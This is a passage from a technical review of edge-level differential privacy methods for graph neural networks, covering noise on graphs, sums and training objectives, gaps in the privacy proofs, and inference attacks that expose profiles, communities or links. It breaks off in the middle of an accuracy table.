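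Zheng and colleagues calculate the sensitivity, Δ, from the smallest number of neighbours that anyone in the graph has. If everyone has at least 10, Δ is 0.19 × C × a, and if someone has only one, it is 0.97 × C × a. But that smallest number is itself private. Removing one friendship can lower it, so the amount of noise depends on the edges it is meant to hide. Smooth sensitivity solves the same problem for triangle counts. A simple fix here is to use the value of Δ for the worst possible graph. This would add little extra noise on the example network, where about five people would have only one friend if friendships were random.

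The proof also has a small gap, because it assumes that a new friendship between Ben and Cleo changes only their two sums. The weights in $\hat A$ depend on how many friends Ben has, so his other friends' sums change slightly too. Including those changes raises the required noise by less than 1% in the two cases above.

### When predictions stop being free

GAP's predictions add no privacy loss as long as they come from stored sums. The sums go out of date when people make new friends, and recomputing them reads all the old friendships again, which adds to epsilon. Weekly updates at epsilon = 1 add up to 52 over a year under simple composition, or about 8 under the Rényi rule. Tuning also adds to epsilon: if a company runs GAP on the real graph with K from 1 to 5, each at epsilon = 1, and keeps only the best model, the total is 2.3 under the Rényi rule.

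One response is to give each update a smaller share of a fixed budget than the last, for example half of what remains. The tenth update then gets about a thousandth of the total and needs so much noise that its result is useless.

PriDyG, Xia and colleagues' system, reads each friendship only once. This is possible because, before scaling, a person's new sum is the old sum plus the vectors of the new friends. PriDyG keeps the old noisy sums, collects new friendships in a buffer, and at each update adds the sums over the buffered friendships, with fresh noise. Even people with no new friends get fresh noise, because an unchanged sum would reveal that they had none. Each friendship belongs to exactly one batch, so by parallel composition the total epsilon is that of a single run, however many updates follow. The encoder has to stay frozen after the first run, because the stored sums contain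 its vectors.

However, the noise accumulates. After M updates, each stored sum contains M + 1 separate noise draws, so the standard deviation of its noise is √(M + 1) times as large. In the example network with epsilon = 1, a year of weekly updates raises σ from 10.7 to 78, and the noise on a sum over 10 friends then has a length of about 310.

PriDyG also loses some information from the second round on. Suppose Ana and Ben are old friends and Ben has just met Cleo. At the next update, Cleo's second-round sum includes Ben's updated vector, which contains information about Ana. But Ana's second-round sum used Ben's old vector, and PriDyG doesn't recompute it, so no information about Cleo reaches Ana. Xia and colleagues prove that information passes along a path only if it crosses older friendships before newer ones. With two rounds, at least half of all the transfers still happen.

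Xia and colleagues report that repeated retraining uses up to three orders of magnitude more epsilon than PriDyG. On their largest graph, the totals were 18,192 and 6. The larger total comes from adding an epsilon of 6 for each of 3,032 runs, and the Rényi rule gives about 2,200. It is fairer to fix the total epsilon and compare how much noise each method needs. If a company plans one run and 52 updates, and recomputes all the sums each time, every run needs a σ √53 times as large as a single run would. PriDyG reaches exactly that noise level at the last update. Its advantages are that the early updates have much less noise and that nobody has to decide the number of updates in advance. However, full retraining loses no paths.

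The √(M + 1) growth isn't inevitable either, although Xia and colleagues call it intrinsic to answering while the graph grows. A standard technique for running totals adds noise to the totals of blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more updates, then adds a few of these noisy totals together to get each running total. After 3,032 updates, this would multiply the noise by at most about 12, compared with 55 for PriDyG.

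PriDyG also handles only new friendships. Subtracting an ended friendship from the sums would mean reading it a second time, and Xia and colleagues leave deletions to future work. Their delta of 0.00001 is too large for two of their four graphs, which have more than a million edges.

To make up for the noise, PriDyG uses a language model whenever the GNN's predicted label is uncertain. The language model's only input is the text attached to a node, such as a paper's abstract. Edge-level privacy doesn't protect this text, so the language model's answers use none of the privacy budget.

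Predicting friendships, for example to suggest new contacts, is harder because the labels a model would learn from are the protected edges. PriDyG mostly avoids training and instead scores a pair by how similar the two people's stored vectors are, which is post-processing. But it needs some labels to decide how much weight to give the language model's predictions, so it sets aside a random 5% of all pairs, applies randomised response to their entries, and leaves any friendships among them out of the initial sums. Each friendship then goes through either the noisy sums or randomised response, but not both, so the total epsilon is the larger of the two rather than their sum.

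## Adding noise to the training objective or the gradients

A company that publishes only a model's trained weights can keep the graph and the sums over neighbours exact and add noise during training instead. The guarantee then covers the weights but not predictions computed from the true friendships, so each method in this section must handle those predictions separately.

### Why clipping gradients fails on graphs

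Training adjusts a model's weights in small steps to lower its loss, which measures how far the predictions are from the known labels. At each step, the training program computes every labelled example's gradient, a vector of the rates at which that example's loss changes with each weight. It then moves the weights in the direction that lowers the total loss.

The usual method for private training, DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), shortens every gradient longer than a limit C to length C, adds the gradients up, and adds Gaussian noise to the sum. With independent examples such as photographs, adding or removing one example adds or removes one gradient, so the sum changes by at most C.

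Removing Ben and Cleo's friendship changes the gradient of every labelled person whose prediction depends on it. Each gradient has length at most C, so it can change by up to 2C if it reverses direction. In the first section's example, one friendship affects 2, 20 or 182 people after one, two or three layers, so the sum of the gradients can change by up to 4C, 40C or 364C. In *GCON*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2024) estimate the number of affected gradients at $2k^{m-1}$ for m layers and at most k neighbours per node.

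Suppose the company trains a two-layer GNN for 100 steps and uses all 1,000 labelled people at each step. For epsilon = 1 and delta = 0.000001, the Rényi formula requires noise with a standard deviation of 53.5 times the sensitivity, or 2,140C, on every weight. The sum of the 1,000 clipped gradients has length at most 1,000C.

Ordinary private training needs less noise because it uses a small random batch at each step, and an example outside the batch can't leak. If the batch is 10 of 1,000 examples, each example has a 1% chance of being included. A friendship that affects 20 labelled people has about an 18% chance of affecting the batch, so sampling protects it much less.

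*Training Differentially Private Graph Neural Networks with Random Walk Sampling* (Ayle, Gosch and colleagues, 2023) cuts the graph into pieces that share no nodes, with one labelled node in each, so one person's data affect only one gradient however many layers the network has. The guarantee covers a person's features, not their edges, and the pieces come from random walks along the true edges. If Ben and Cleo's friendship is removed, a walk that would have crossed it goes elsewhere, which can change several pieces at once, so the proof doesn't establish edge-level privacy.

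### GCON: one random term in the objective

Wei and colleagues add noise once, to the function that training minimises. They adapt objective perturbation, a technique that Chaudhuri and co-authors developed for independent data. GCON works as follows:

1. An encoder like GAP's, which uses no edges, gives each person a short vector of length 1.
2. GCON mixes the vectors along friendships for m rounds. In each round, a person's new vector is a share 1 − a of the average over that person and their friends, plus a share a of the person's original vector. The number a is called the restart probability.
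3. A linear model, with one set of weights per class, learns to predict labels from the mixed vectors. Its loss includes a random term.
4. The company finds the weights that minimise this loss and releases them.

The privacy proof needs a limit on how far one friendship can move the mixed vectors, added up over everyone in the network. Suppose Ben has 10 friends and loses Cleo. His average over 11 vectors becomes an average over 10, which moves it by at most 2/11. In the next round his friends take in part of this change. If they have 10 friends each, every one of them takes in 1/11 of it, so the total hardly grows. In the worst case Ben's friends know nobody else, and each takes in half. Even then, each round adds at most 1 to the total for Ben and 1 for Cleo. The restart shrinks what earlier rounds left behind, and the total stays below

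$$\Psi = \frac{2(1-a)}{a}\left[1-(1-a)^m\right].$$

With a = 0.8, the limit is 0.48 after two rounds and never exceeds 0.5. With a = 0.2, it is 2.9 after two rounds, 7.1 after ten, and at most 8. The formula doesn't include the number of friends, and a friendship counts as one undirected edge, so epsilon needs no correction like the one for GAP.

The function that GCON minimises is

$$\frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i=1}^{n_1} L(\Theta; z_i, y_i) + \frac{\Lambda}{2}\lVert\Theta\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{n_1}\,B\odot\Theta ,$$

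where $\Theta$ holds the weights, $n_1$ is the number of labelled people, and $z_i$ and $y_i$ are person i's mixed vector and label. The middle term discourages large weights. In the last term, GCON multiplies each weight by its own random number from $B$ and adds up the results. (When epsilon is tight, GCON also increases the middle term.)

The function has to be strongly convex, meaning it is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, so GCON uses a linear model with no learned layers between rounds. At the lowest point the total slope is zero, so the slope of the random term exactly cancels the slope of everything else. For any weights the company might publish, exactly one value of $B$ would have produced them with Ben and Cleo's friendship in the graph, and exactly one without it. The two values differ by an amount proportional to $\Psi$. GCON draws $B$ from a distribution whose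 density falls exponentially with the length of $B$, so both values are almost equally likely. The proof also has to limit how much the friendship changes the function's curvature, which uses a share of epsilon.

For example, take two classes, 16 numbers per person, 1,000 labelled people, a = 0.8, two rounds and $\Lambda$ = 0.1. At epsilon = 1 and delta = 0.000001, the formulas give each class a random vector with an average length of about 18. Because the loss averages over 1,000 people, this moves each class's weights by at most 0.18 on average, and those weights can have a length of up to 5. With a = 0.2 and ten rounds instead, the random vector would be more than a hundred times as long. Wei and colleagues recommend a restart probability of at least 0.4 and no more than ten rounds.

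The number of training steps doesn't affect epsilon, because the proof concerns only the minimum of the training objective, not the path to it. But the proof assumes that training reaches the exact minimum, while real training stops close to it. A company could bound the remaining distance, which is easy to calculate for a bowl-shaped function, and add a little noise to the final weights to cover it. In their experiments, Wei and colleagues set delta to one over the number of edges, which is larger than the standard advice allows.

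### Predictions that use a person's own links

The privacy guarantee on GCON's weights doesn't cover the friendships the model uses to make predictions. Wei and colleagues assume that people only request predictions about themselves. When Ana requests one, the model mixes her vector once with those of her direct friends, without adding noise. She already knows who her friends are, and the calculation uses no other friendships, so the answer doesn't reveal any friendships she didn't already know about.

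Like the privacy definition of Chien and colleagues, this works only if nobody else sees Ana's prediction. If the example company sent its cancellation predictions to a marketing partner, the partner's copy would need its own noise.

Another problem is that the model may learn from vectors that went through ten rounds but has to predict from vectors that went through one. In the experiments at epsilon = 4, accuracy fell quickly with more rounds when the restart probability was 0.2. Wei and colleagues attribute this to the larger noise. But on public graphs, where predictions could use all the rounds, accuracy kept improving up to about ten rounds, so the mismatch between training and prediction probably explains part of the fall.

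### Training split between two companies

Sometimes the links and the labels belong to different organisations. A payment company might know its customers' features and who paid whom, while a bank knows which customers committed fraud. *Privacy-preserving design of graph neural networks with applications to vertical federated learning* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents VESPER, a system that trains a GNN in this setting without showing the bank any individual payment link.

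At each step, the payment company picks a batch of customers and samples a limited number of neighbours for each, then neighbours of those neighbours, going out as many hops as the GNN has layers. It runs the GNN on this sample, adds Gaussian noise to the sums in every layer, and sends the resulting vectors to the bank. The bank compares its predictions with its labels and sends gradients back, which the payment company uses to update the GNN.

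The noise goes into the sums, as in GAP, but the layers keep changing during training, so every step reads the links again and uses more of the privacy budget. Sampling offsets this on large graphs. With two layers and at most 10 neighbours per person, one link can affect the results for at most 22 labelled people. With 200,000 labelled people and batches of 100, a given link has at most a 1.1% chance of affecting a step. With 1,000 labelled people and batches of 10, that limit is about 20%. Predictions after training need further noisy passes, which also use epsilon.

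Wu and colleagues found that this version struggles on sparse graphs. Their second version, designed for those graphs, replaces sums with weighted averages and ignores the links of anyone with fewer than a minimum number of neighbours. They argue that each remaining link then has little influence, so less noise is enough. With a minimum of 10, their formula gives a sensitivity of 0.21 instead of 1.41.

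As they describe it, the privacy guarantee fails for a person with exactly the minimum number of neighbours. If the minimum is 10 and Ben loses one of his 10 neighbours, the model ignores the other nine as well, and his vector can change by a distance of 1 or more. The stated epsilon is therefore too low. Wu and colleagues tested the method on a sparse payment network at epsilon = 4, measuring AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random risky user above a random safe one, where 50% is guessing. The edge-free baseline reached 71.3%, the version with sums 67.0%, and the version with the minimum 73.6%. The only version that beat the baseline was therefore the one with the faulty guarantee.

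### LPGNet: counting links into groups

*LPGNet* (Kolluri, Baluta and colleagues, 2022) gives an ordinary neural network a few noisy counts in place of the graph. A first network predicts a label for each person from features alone, and these labels divide people into groups. LPGNet then counts each person's links into each group and adds noise to the counts. A second network learns from the features and the noisy counts. Its predictions can define better groups for another round of counting, which increases the total epsilon.

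Suppose the first network expects seven of Ana's friends to stay and three to cancel, so her counts are seven and three. Ben and Cleo's friendship adds 1 to one of Ben's counts and 1 to one of Cleo's, so Laplace noise with scale 2/epsilon is enough to protect it. At epsilon = 1, the noise in each count has a standard deviation of 2.8, and Ana's counts remain partly visible. Splitting the same total epsilon evenly over two rounds doubles the standard deviation to 5.7.

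A count of this kind is a sum over neighbours in which each neighbour adds 1 to one position and 0 to the rest. As in GAP, training and predictions can therefore use the stored results without increasing epsilon. LPGNet suits tasks with few classes, because each class adds another noisy number per person. It also discards everything about Ana's friends except their predicted labels.

### When the edges are also the labels

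In link prediction, a model learns to give real friendships high scores and pairs of strangers low ones, for example to suggest new friends. Each friendship is then a training example. Whether this makes privacy harder to protect depends on what the model uses to calculate a score.

In *Differentially Private Relational Learning with Entity-level Privacy Guarantees*, Huang, Yin and colleagues (2025) train an encoder that turns a person's own attributes, such as a text, into a vector. They score a pair of people by comparing their vectors. Friendships are used only as training examples. If the program picks strangers for comparison without consulting the friend list, each friendship affects only its own example. DP-SGD then gives edge-level privacy with a sensitivity of C, as it would if the examples were photographs. Predictions use no edges, so the guarantee covers them too.

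Huang and colleagues aim for node-level privacy, which is harder because one person can appear in many examples. Capping each person's number of friends isn't enough, because the program could randomly pick the same person as the stranger in every example of a batch. Their method picks each person as a stranger at most once per batch. It also clips an example more strongly if anyone in it appears often, which reduces the sensitivity to 2C.

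A GNN that reads the graph around each pair has the original problem again. *Differentially Private Graph Neural Networks for Link Prediction* (Ran, Ye and colleagues, 2024) introduces DPLP for this case. DPLP caps each person's number of friends at D, extracts a small subgraph around each friendship and each sampled pair of strangers, and trains a GNN on the subgraphs, clipping gradients to norm C and adding noise. If one friendship appears in at most M subgraphs, the sensitivity is at most 2CM.

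If each subgraph contains all the direct friends of both people, M is 240 with a cap of 10 and one pair of strangers for each friendship. DPLP's improved version keeps only the friendships on short paths between the two people. With paths of two steps, these are the links to their common friends, and M falls to 2D, or 20. Ben and Cleo's friendship can then affect only the pairs made up of Ben and one of Cleo's friends, or Cleo and one of Ben's.

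The larger limit also leaves some people out. In DPLP, every person picks their own strangers, and the figure of 240 includes the strangers Ben picks but not the people who pick Ben, whose number has no upper limit. The short-path version avoids this problem because only friends of Ben and Cleo can be involved in two-step paths.

A smaller error affects both versions. DPLP uses a tenth of epsilon on a noisy tally of how many people have each number of friends, which helps to choose the cap and the path length. Ran and colleagues put the sensitivity of this tally at √2. But if Ben and Cleo both have 10 friends and stop being friends, the number of people with 10 friends falls by two and the number with nine rises by two. That is a distance of √8, so the tally needs twice as much noise.

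Ran and colleagues tested DPLP on four small graphs at epsilon = 4. On a network of yeast proteins with about 10 links each, the short-path version of DPLP had an AUC of 92.0%, compared with 97.9% for a non-private GNN and 54.8% for LapGraph. On a denser network of political blogs, LapGraph came closer to DPLP, with an AUC of 85.1% against 90.8%.

These scores measure how well the model works, but the guarantee covers only its weights. To score Ana and Cleo, the trained GNN looks up the true paths between them and adds no noise, so an outsider who can request scores for arbitrary pairs learns about real friendships. *Differentially Private Link Prediction With Protected Connections* (2019) presents a different method, also called DPLP, that adds noise to the scores, which changes the order of the suggestions. It protects a selected set of pairs instead of every edge, and leaves protection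 against attackers who combine answers from several queries to future work.

### The three places to add noise

The last column of the table combines two kinds of method, because both protect the weights and not the data that predictions use.

| | Noise on the graph (EdgeRand, LapGraph) | Noise on the sums (GAP) | Noise on the objective or gradients (GCON, DPLP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company may release | The noisy graph and anything computed from it | The noisy sums, the weights and the predictions | The weights |
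| Are predictions covered? | Yes, any number | Yes, if they use the stored sums | Only if the model uses no edges to predict. GCON can also show people their own predictions |
| How the cost grows | With the number of possible pairs, but not with layers or training steps | With the square root of the number of rounds, but not with training steps | GCON: levels off with more rounds and doesn't depend on training steps. Clipped gradients: with every step, and steeply with layers |
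| Which graphs suit it | Small or dense graphs, at a large epsilon | Graphs where most people have dozens of links or more | GCON: sparse graphs where linked people tend to share labels, with many labelled people. DPLP: graphs with many training edges, where common friends help to predict links |

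## What edge-level protection leaves exposed

Edge-level differential privacy limits what an output reveals about one edge. A company can meet this guarantee and still expose people's profiles, the groups they belong to and the overall shape of the network. The guarantee doesn't cover node data, and noise sized to hide one edge is too small to hide a fact that shows up in many edges.

### Features, labels and presence in the data

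GAP trains its encoder on features and labels without adding noise. It stores a table with the encoder's output for each person alongside the noisy sums, so the table includes 16 exact numbers computed from Ana's profile. If the company gives this table to another team, the edge-level epsilon doesn't change, even if the team can work out Ana's age from those numbers.

Trained weights can also reveal whose data the company used, because predictions tend to be more confident for people in the training data. Sajadmanesh and colleagues tested a membership inference attack, which exploits this difference. On their Facebook graph, the attack ranked a random person from the training data above a random person outside it 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The target was an ordinary neural network that used only people's features and no friendships, so its edge-level epsilon was 0. When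 they trained the same kind of network with node-level privacy at epsilon = 16, the figure fell to 55%.

How much this matters depends on how the company chose the people. In the example network, everyone is in the graph, and the attack reveals only whose labels the company used. Yıldırım and Khosla (2026), in *Bayesian Membership Privacy for Graph Neural Networks*, consider membership poorly defined in this transductive setting. But membership can be very sensitive when a company trains on a selected group. In their example, a platform trains a mental-health classifier on users it has flagged as vulnerable, based on private signals such as deleted posts. Even if Ana's friends and age are public, learning that she was in the training data reveals that the platform considers her vulnerable. Absence can be sensitive too. If an employer trains a model on the people shortlisted for executive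 roles, learning that someone is missing from the data reveals that they weren't shortlisted.

An attacker can also infer a person's label from the people around them. *Auditing Privacy Risks in LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks* (2026) includes an attack that takes a majority vote over the labels of a person's neighbours. If there are two labels and each of Ana's 10 friends independently has an 80% chance of sharing hers, the vote is right about 98% of the time. The attacker needs to know who her friends are and what labels they have. If both are already visible, edge-level noise does not prevent the attack.

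Edge-level noise does limit another attack in the same audit, in which the attacker connects a fake account to Ana and reads the model's prediction for that account. If Ana's label can affect that prediction only through this one link, then at epsilon = 1 and delta = 0, changing her label changes the probability of any prediction by at most a factor of e² (about 7.4). With ten fake accounts, the limit rises to e²⁰, which is too large to protect her label.

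### Links that occur together

Suppose Dana may have joined a team of ten people who all work together, so she is linked to all ten of them or to none. The company publishes the number of these links with Laplace noise of scale 1, which gives each link an epsilon of 1. The true number is either 10 or 0, so an attacker who guesses "on the team" whenever the published number is above 5 is wrong only 0.34% of the time.

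The two possible graphs differ by ten edges, so by group privacy, Dana's membership of the team has an epsilon of 10. An attacker who starts out 0.1% sure that she is on the team can end up 95.7% sure. The individual links are no safer, because anyone who knows that Dana is on the team also knows that she works with her teammate Eli. At a false-positive rate of 0.34%, epsilon = 1 seems to limit detection of the Dana–Eli link to 0.92%, but this test detects it 99.66% of the time.

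The mechanism still satisfies the definition, which compares two graphs that differ only in the Dana–Eli link, but an attacker who knows how the team works can rule out one of them. Kifer and Machanavajjhala made this argument in 2011. Machanavajjhala's lecture *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy* (2012) illustrates it with a count of the links between two communities, where a link between Bob and Alice leads to many others. Suppose the communities have about 500 links between them if Bob and Alice are friends and about 200 if they aren't. Even at epsilon = 0.1, the noise on the count has a standard deviation of only 14, so an attacker can tell from the published count whether they are friends.

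In *Interpreting Network Differential Privacy*, Hehir, Niu and Slavković (2025) give a similar example, in which cooperation between two queens changes how often all the other insects in a hive cooperate. The larger the hive, the more certain an attacker can be about whether the queens cooperate, whatever the epsilon. They also found that many papers, including the one that defined edge-level privacy, describe it as hiding any single edge from an attacker. They prove that this is true if edges are independent, but the papers often don't state any such condition.

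They also prove a weaker limit for links that depend on each other. Suppose that learning whether Ana and Ben are friends changes the probability of any version of the rest of the graph by at most a factor of $e^{\alpha}$. The odds of their friendship can then grow by at most

$$e^{\varepsilon+\alpha}$$

instead of $e^{\varepsilon}$. For example, if the odds of a friendship are at most 20 times as high in the most favourable surroundings as in the least favourable, α is at most ln 20, or about 3. An epsilon of 1 then limits an attacker only as much as an epsilon of 4 would with independent links. If every shared friend doubles the odds, the formula gives no useful limit, because two people in the example network could share up to 9,998 friends. In the team example α is infinite, because nine of the ten links can't exist without the tenth, and only the limit of 10 epsilon remains.

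Public facts can have a similar effect. Many services show exact friend counts on profile pages. Removing Ben and Cleo's friendship would lower both of their counts, so an attacker who has seen the counts can rule out that graph. The closest graph with the same counts lacks two of the friendships and has two new ones, a difference of four edges. At epsilon = 1, the guarantee lets output probabilities differ by a factor of up to e⁴, or about 54.6, between the two closest graphs the attacker still considers possible. Machanavajjhala describes a similar problem in tables, where an attacker who knows the exact row and column totals can average away most of the noise in the cells.

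Kifer and Machanavajjhala propose an alternative framework called Pufferfish. The data holder lists the secrets to protect and the ways in which the data could have arisen, and the noise has to hide each secret in all of those cases. Hiding Dana's membership of the team at an epsilon of 1 requires adding noise of scale 10 to the count, instead of scale 1. But someone has to know about the team in advance.

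### Communities and well-connected people

A community involves many more edges than a team of ten. In the earlier example of 100 communities of 100 people, each has about 250 friendships among its members, while a random group of 100 people would have about five. At epsilon = 1, the noise on a community's friendship count has a standard deviation of 1.4, so the company can publish almost exactly how close-knit the group is. Hiding the community would take noise scaled to the difference of about 245 edges. Revealing the cluster hardly matters for a group of football fans, but for a banned political group, its existence may be the most dangerous fact in the data.

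Edge-level protection also doesn't hide who the best-connected people are. At epsilon = 1, the company can publish everyone's friend count with noise that has a standard deviation of 2.8, which is too small to hide that someone has about 300 friends.

### Guesses from general patterns

A common reply is that a model is supposed to learn patterns like these. Suppose the company's model shows that people who share a school and a year of birth are much more likely to be friends. An attacker could use this to guess that Ana and Ben are friends. But the pattern comes from 25,000 friendships, and the attacker would make the same guess if the company had deleted Ana and Ben's friendship from the data before training.

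Differential privacy guarantees only that including one friendship makes little difference to the output. Hehir and colleagues quote Dwork's 2006 explanation that a bad disclosure can still occur, but "it will not be the presence of her data that causes it". They also cite Frank McSherry's distinction between "your secrets", which others can learn only if you share your data, and "secrets about you", which include anything sensitive that others could work out without it. Differential privacy protects the first and makes no general guarantee about the second.

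Preventing every inference would also make the output useless. Machanavajjhala shows that if an attacker could have any prior belief, the output would have to be nearly the same for any two datasets. The released friendship count would then have to be nearly the same for a network with no friendships and one in which everyone is friends. At epsilon = 1, this would require Laplace noise with a scale of 49,995,000, for a true count of 50,000.

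Edge-level differential privacy can still let an attacker correctly guess a hidden friendship. Suppose 2,000 pairs of people in a social network list the same small employer, and 1,800 of these pairs are friends. The company that runs the network publishes the number of friendships among them at epsilon = 0.1. The noise has a standard deviation of about 14, so the published count still shows that about 90% of such pairs are friends. Ana and Ben have hidden their friend lists, but their profiles list the same small employer. A stranger who thought there was a 0.1% chance that they were friends can now raise that estimate to about 90%.

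Under the odds formula with epsilon = 0.1, Ana and Ben's own friendship can raise the estimated probability that they are friends from 0.1% to at most 0.11%. The rest of the increase comes from data about other pairs. The noise still hides whether Ana and Ben are one of the few pairs who aren't friends, but that hardly helps them if they are friends. Removing their friendship from the data or using a smaller epsilon would barely change the guess. To prevent it, they would have to hide their employer, or the company would have to stop publishing the pattern.

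*Private Graph Data Release* (2021), a survey, describes an experiment on real social networks in which an attacker inferred sensitive information about a user by combining differentially private answers with the user's social ties.

The argument that a release reveals only general patterns is weakest when a pattern comes from only a few people. Five members of a support group form ten pairs. If all of them are friends and a company publishes the number of friendships in the group at epsilon = 1, the result will be close to 10. That count describes five particular people, so calling it a general pattern would be misleading.

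Hehir and colleagues also note that a friendship has no single owner. If Ana withholds her friend list, Ben's list may still include her, so it isn't clear what it would mean for the company not to have her data. *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (2026) describes a similar problem with contagious diseases, where removing one patient's record doesn't remove the risk to that patient, because the records of infected relatives are strong clues. The meaningful comparison is with a database that contains none of these records. For Dana, it would be with a graph that has none of her ten team links.

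### Rebuilding part of a graph from predictions

In *Safeguarding Graph Neural Networks against Topology Inference Attacks*, Fu and colleagues tested whether edge-level methods hide a graph's structure. Each target is a group of 100 nodes, which the researchers built by starting at a random node and following edges outwards. The attacker knows every node's features and the number of edges in the target, and can request any node's predicted label probabilities as often as needed. The attacker ranks the 4,950 pairs of nodes in the target and guesses that the highest-ranked pairs are edges, choosing as many pairs as there are edges.

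Similarity attacks rank pairs of nodes higher when their predictions are similar. The influence attack ranks pairs higher when changing one node strongly affects the prediction for the other, since in a GNN such effects travel along edges. The influence attack also requires someone to be able to change the model's inputs, which the study's description of the attacker doesn't mention. A service that answers only from stored predictions wouldn't allow this.

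The study measures leakage as the number of edges that the real and guessed graphs have in common, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. This is lower than the share of guessed edges that are real. On Cora, a similarity attack on an unprotected GNN had a leakage of 28%, but about 42% of its guessed edges were real. Random guessing there gives a leakage of 1.7%, which implies that a target has about 160 edges. The influence attack rebuilt the unprotected graph perfectly, including its communities and best-connected nodes.

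The table shows the results on Cora at epsilon = 7, with the more successful of the two similarity attacks for each method.

| Method | Leakage, influence attack | Leakage, similarity attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 100% | 28.1% | 83.4% |
| EdgeRand | 96.2% | 25.5% | 74.0% |
| LapGraph | 72.2% | 26.1% | 61.6% |
| Eclipse | 29.5% | 18.6% | 72.5% |
| LPGNet | 17.1% | 24.7% | 70.1% |
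| PrivGraph | 13.4% | 2.9% | 43.9% |
| GAP | 1.5% | 4.6% | 59.5% |

Fu and colleagues conclude that none of the six methods is a satisfactory defence, because each either leaks too much or loses too much accuracy. They attribute the high leakage of EdgeRand and LapGraph to the noise often leaving the ranking of the pairs unchanged. For EdgeRand, this happens because there is very little noise. At epsilon = 7, randomised response flips about one entry in 1,100, which adds only about four false edges to a target and usually removes none, so the noisy copy is almost identical to the real graph.

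The next table compares the leakage that Fu and colleagues report for EdgeRand with a simple estimate. The estimate assumes that the attacker has the noisy copy itself and picks about 160 of its edges at random.

| Epsilon | False edges added to the target | Estimated leakage | Reported leakage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,288 | 4% | 10.6% | 30.0% |
| 3 | 227 | 25% | 22.6% | 30.0% |
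| 5 | 32 | 72% | 71.1% | 60.4% |
| 7 | 4 | 95% | 96.2% | 74.0% |
| 9 | 0.6 | 99% | 99.98% | 81.3% |

From epsilon = 3 upwards, the two are close, so the attack seems to recover the noisy graph and little else. The guarantee also allows this much leakage. About 3.3% of the pairs in a target are connected, and by the odds formula, an attacker who starts with 3.3% confidence that a pair is connected can reach 97% at epsilon = 7. EdgeRand's failure at epsilon = 7 is therefore evidence that the budget was too large, not that the edge is the wrong unit to protect.

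The similarity attacks provide better evidence for that conclusion. On LastFM, a social network, the highest leakage for LPGNet was 22.5% at epsilon = 1 and 22.8% at epsilon = 9, compared with 4.3% for random guessing. At epsilon = 1, about 37% of the guessed edges were real. Under the odds formula, an attacker who knows only the density can reach at most 20%, so this attacker must have gained from public features or from links that occur together. The attack probably works because friends tend to have the same label, so people with similar predictions are often friends. A smaller epsilon hardly affects guesses based on this general pattern.

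Eclipse's leakage on Cora also changes little with epsilon, rising from 22.7% at epsilon = 1 to 29.7% at epsilon = 9. This fits the flaw described earlier, that Eclipse adds no noise to its main patterns.

GAP kept the influence attack at the level of random guessing. GAP's classification accuracy on Cora was 59.5%, far below the unprotected GNN's 83.4%, but Fu and colleagues exaggerate the loss when they compare it to random guessing between two classes. Cora has seven classes, so random guessing would be right about 14% of the time. Cora is also a hard case for GAP because it has about four links per node. The study doesn't include an edge-free baseline, so it doesn't show how much an attacker can learn from public features alone.

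### Training on a graph with no real edges

Fu and colleagues propose a defence called Private Graph Reconstruction (PGR), which trains the released model on a substitute graph that has no edges in common with the real one:

1. Train an ordinary GNN on the real graph and record its predicted labels for the unlabelled nodes.
2. Create a graph with the same nodes and no edges.
3. Estimate, for every unconnected pair, how much an edge between them would help a GNN trained on the new graph to reproduce the recorded labels.
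4. Add the most helpful edge, skipping any pair that has an edge in the real graph.
5. Train for one more step and repeat from step 3 until the new graph has the chosen number of edges.

On Cora, PGR reduced leakage under the influence attack from 100% to 0.8% and under the similarity attack from 28% to 3%, with no loss of accuracy. The largest accuracy loss for any model and graph in the main comparison was 0.9%. PGR was less successful at hiding individual links. When Fu and colleagues tested a similarity attack on 500 linked and 500 unlinked pairs of nodes from Cora, it classified 66% correctly, compared with 85% without PGR and 50% for guessing.

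PGR has no formal guarantee, as Fu and colleagues acknowledge. It uses the real edges without noise twice, to train the GNN in step 1 and to skip connected pairs in step 4. Skipping those pairs is enough to prevent PGR from satisfying differential privacy with any finite epsilon when delta is 0. If Ana and Ben are friends, PGR never connects them in the new graph, but if they aren't, it might. An attacker who sees an edge between them in the new graph therefore knows that they aren't friends.

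Fu and colleagues tested an attacker who knows how PGR works, tries to infer the edges of the new graph, and rules those pairs out as real edges. This raised leakage by at most 0.4 percentage points. They did not test a stronger attacker, who might rerun steps 2 to 5 without the skipping, using the released model's predictions in place of the recorded labels. Any pair that this rerun connects early but that is missing from PGR's graph is a good candidate for a real edge.

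To provide a guarantee, Fu and colleagues combine PGR with an existing edge-level method to make DP-PGR. The recorded labels then come from a differentially private GNN. If the edge-level method produces a noisy graph, step 4 skips that graph's edges instead of the real ones. Otherwise, it skips nothing. The remaining steps are post-processing, so the total epsilon is that of the edge-level method. The new graph may contain some real edges because step 4 no longer checks against the real graph.

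DP-PGR's privacy guarantee is no stronger than that of the method it builds on. Its main experiment uses Eclipse, so it inherits the problem of Eclipse's unprotected patterns. In their experiments, Fu and colleagues also set the number of edges in the new graph as a share of the number in the real graph. The real count needs its own noise, as with *EdgeRefine*.

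## Measuring what privacy costs in accuracy

A private model's accuracy should be compared with both the best model without noise and the edge-free baseline, which learns from features alone and has an edge-level epsilon of 0. Suppose the company's private model predicts cancellations correctly for 76% of people and an ordinary GNN reaches 80%. The loss from privacy looks small, but if a model that ignores friendships also reaches 76%, the private model has used its privacy budget without improving accuracy.

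The two references give a simple measure of how much of the links' value survives the noise:

$$\text{share of the gain kept}=\frac{\text{private accuracy}-\text{baseline accuracy}}{\text{non-private accuracy}-\text{baseline accuracy}} .$$

If a baseline is 70% accurate, a non-private GNN 80%, and a private model 73%, the private model loses 7 points to privacy but keeps only 30% of the GNN's gain over the baseline. If that share is zero or less, the private model is no more accurate than the baseline, and the company should publish the baseline.

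### GAP's experiment

Sajadmanesh and colleagues report both references. Their three graphs are Facebook friendships among students at one university, where the task is to predict a student's class year, and the Reddit and Amazon graphs described earlier. They trained on 75% of the nodes, averaged ten runs and gave confidence intervals. They added noise to the graph using a variant of randomised response that keeps the noisy graph sparser than EdgeRand does. The accuracies below are for epsilon = 4.

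| | Facebook | Reddit | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 26,406 | 116,713 | 1,790,731 |
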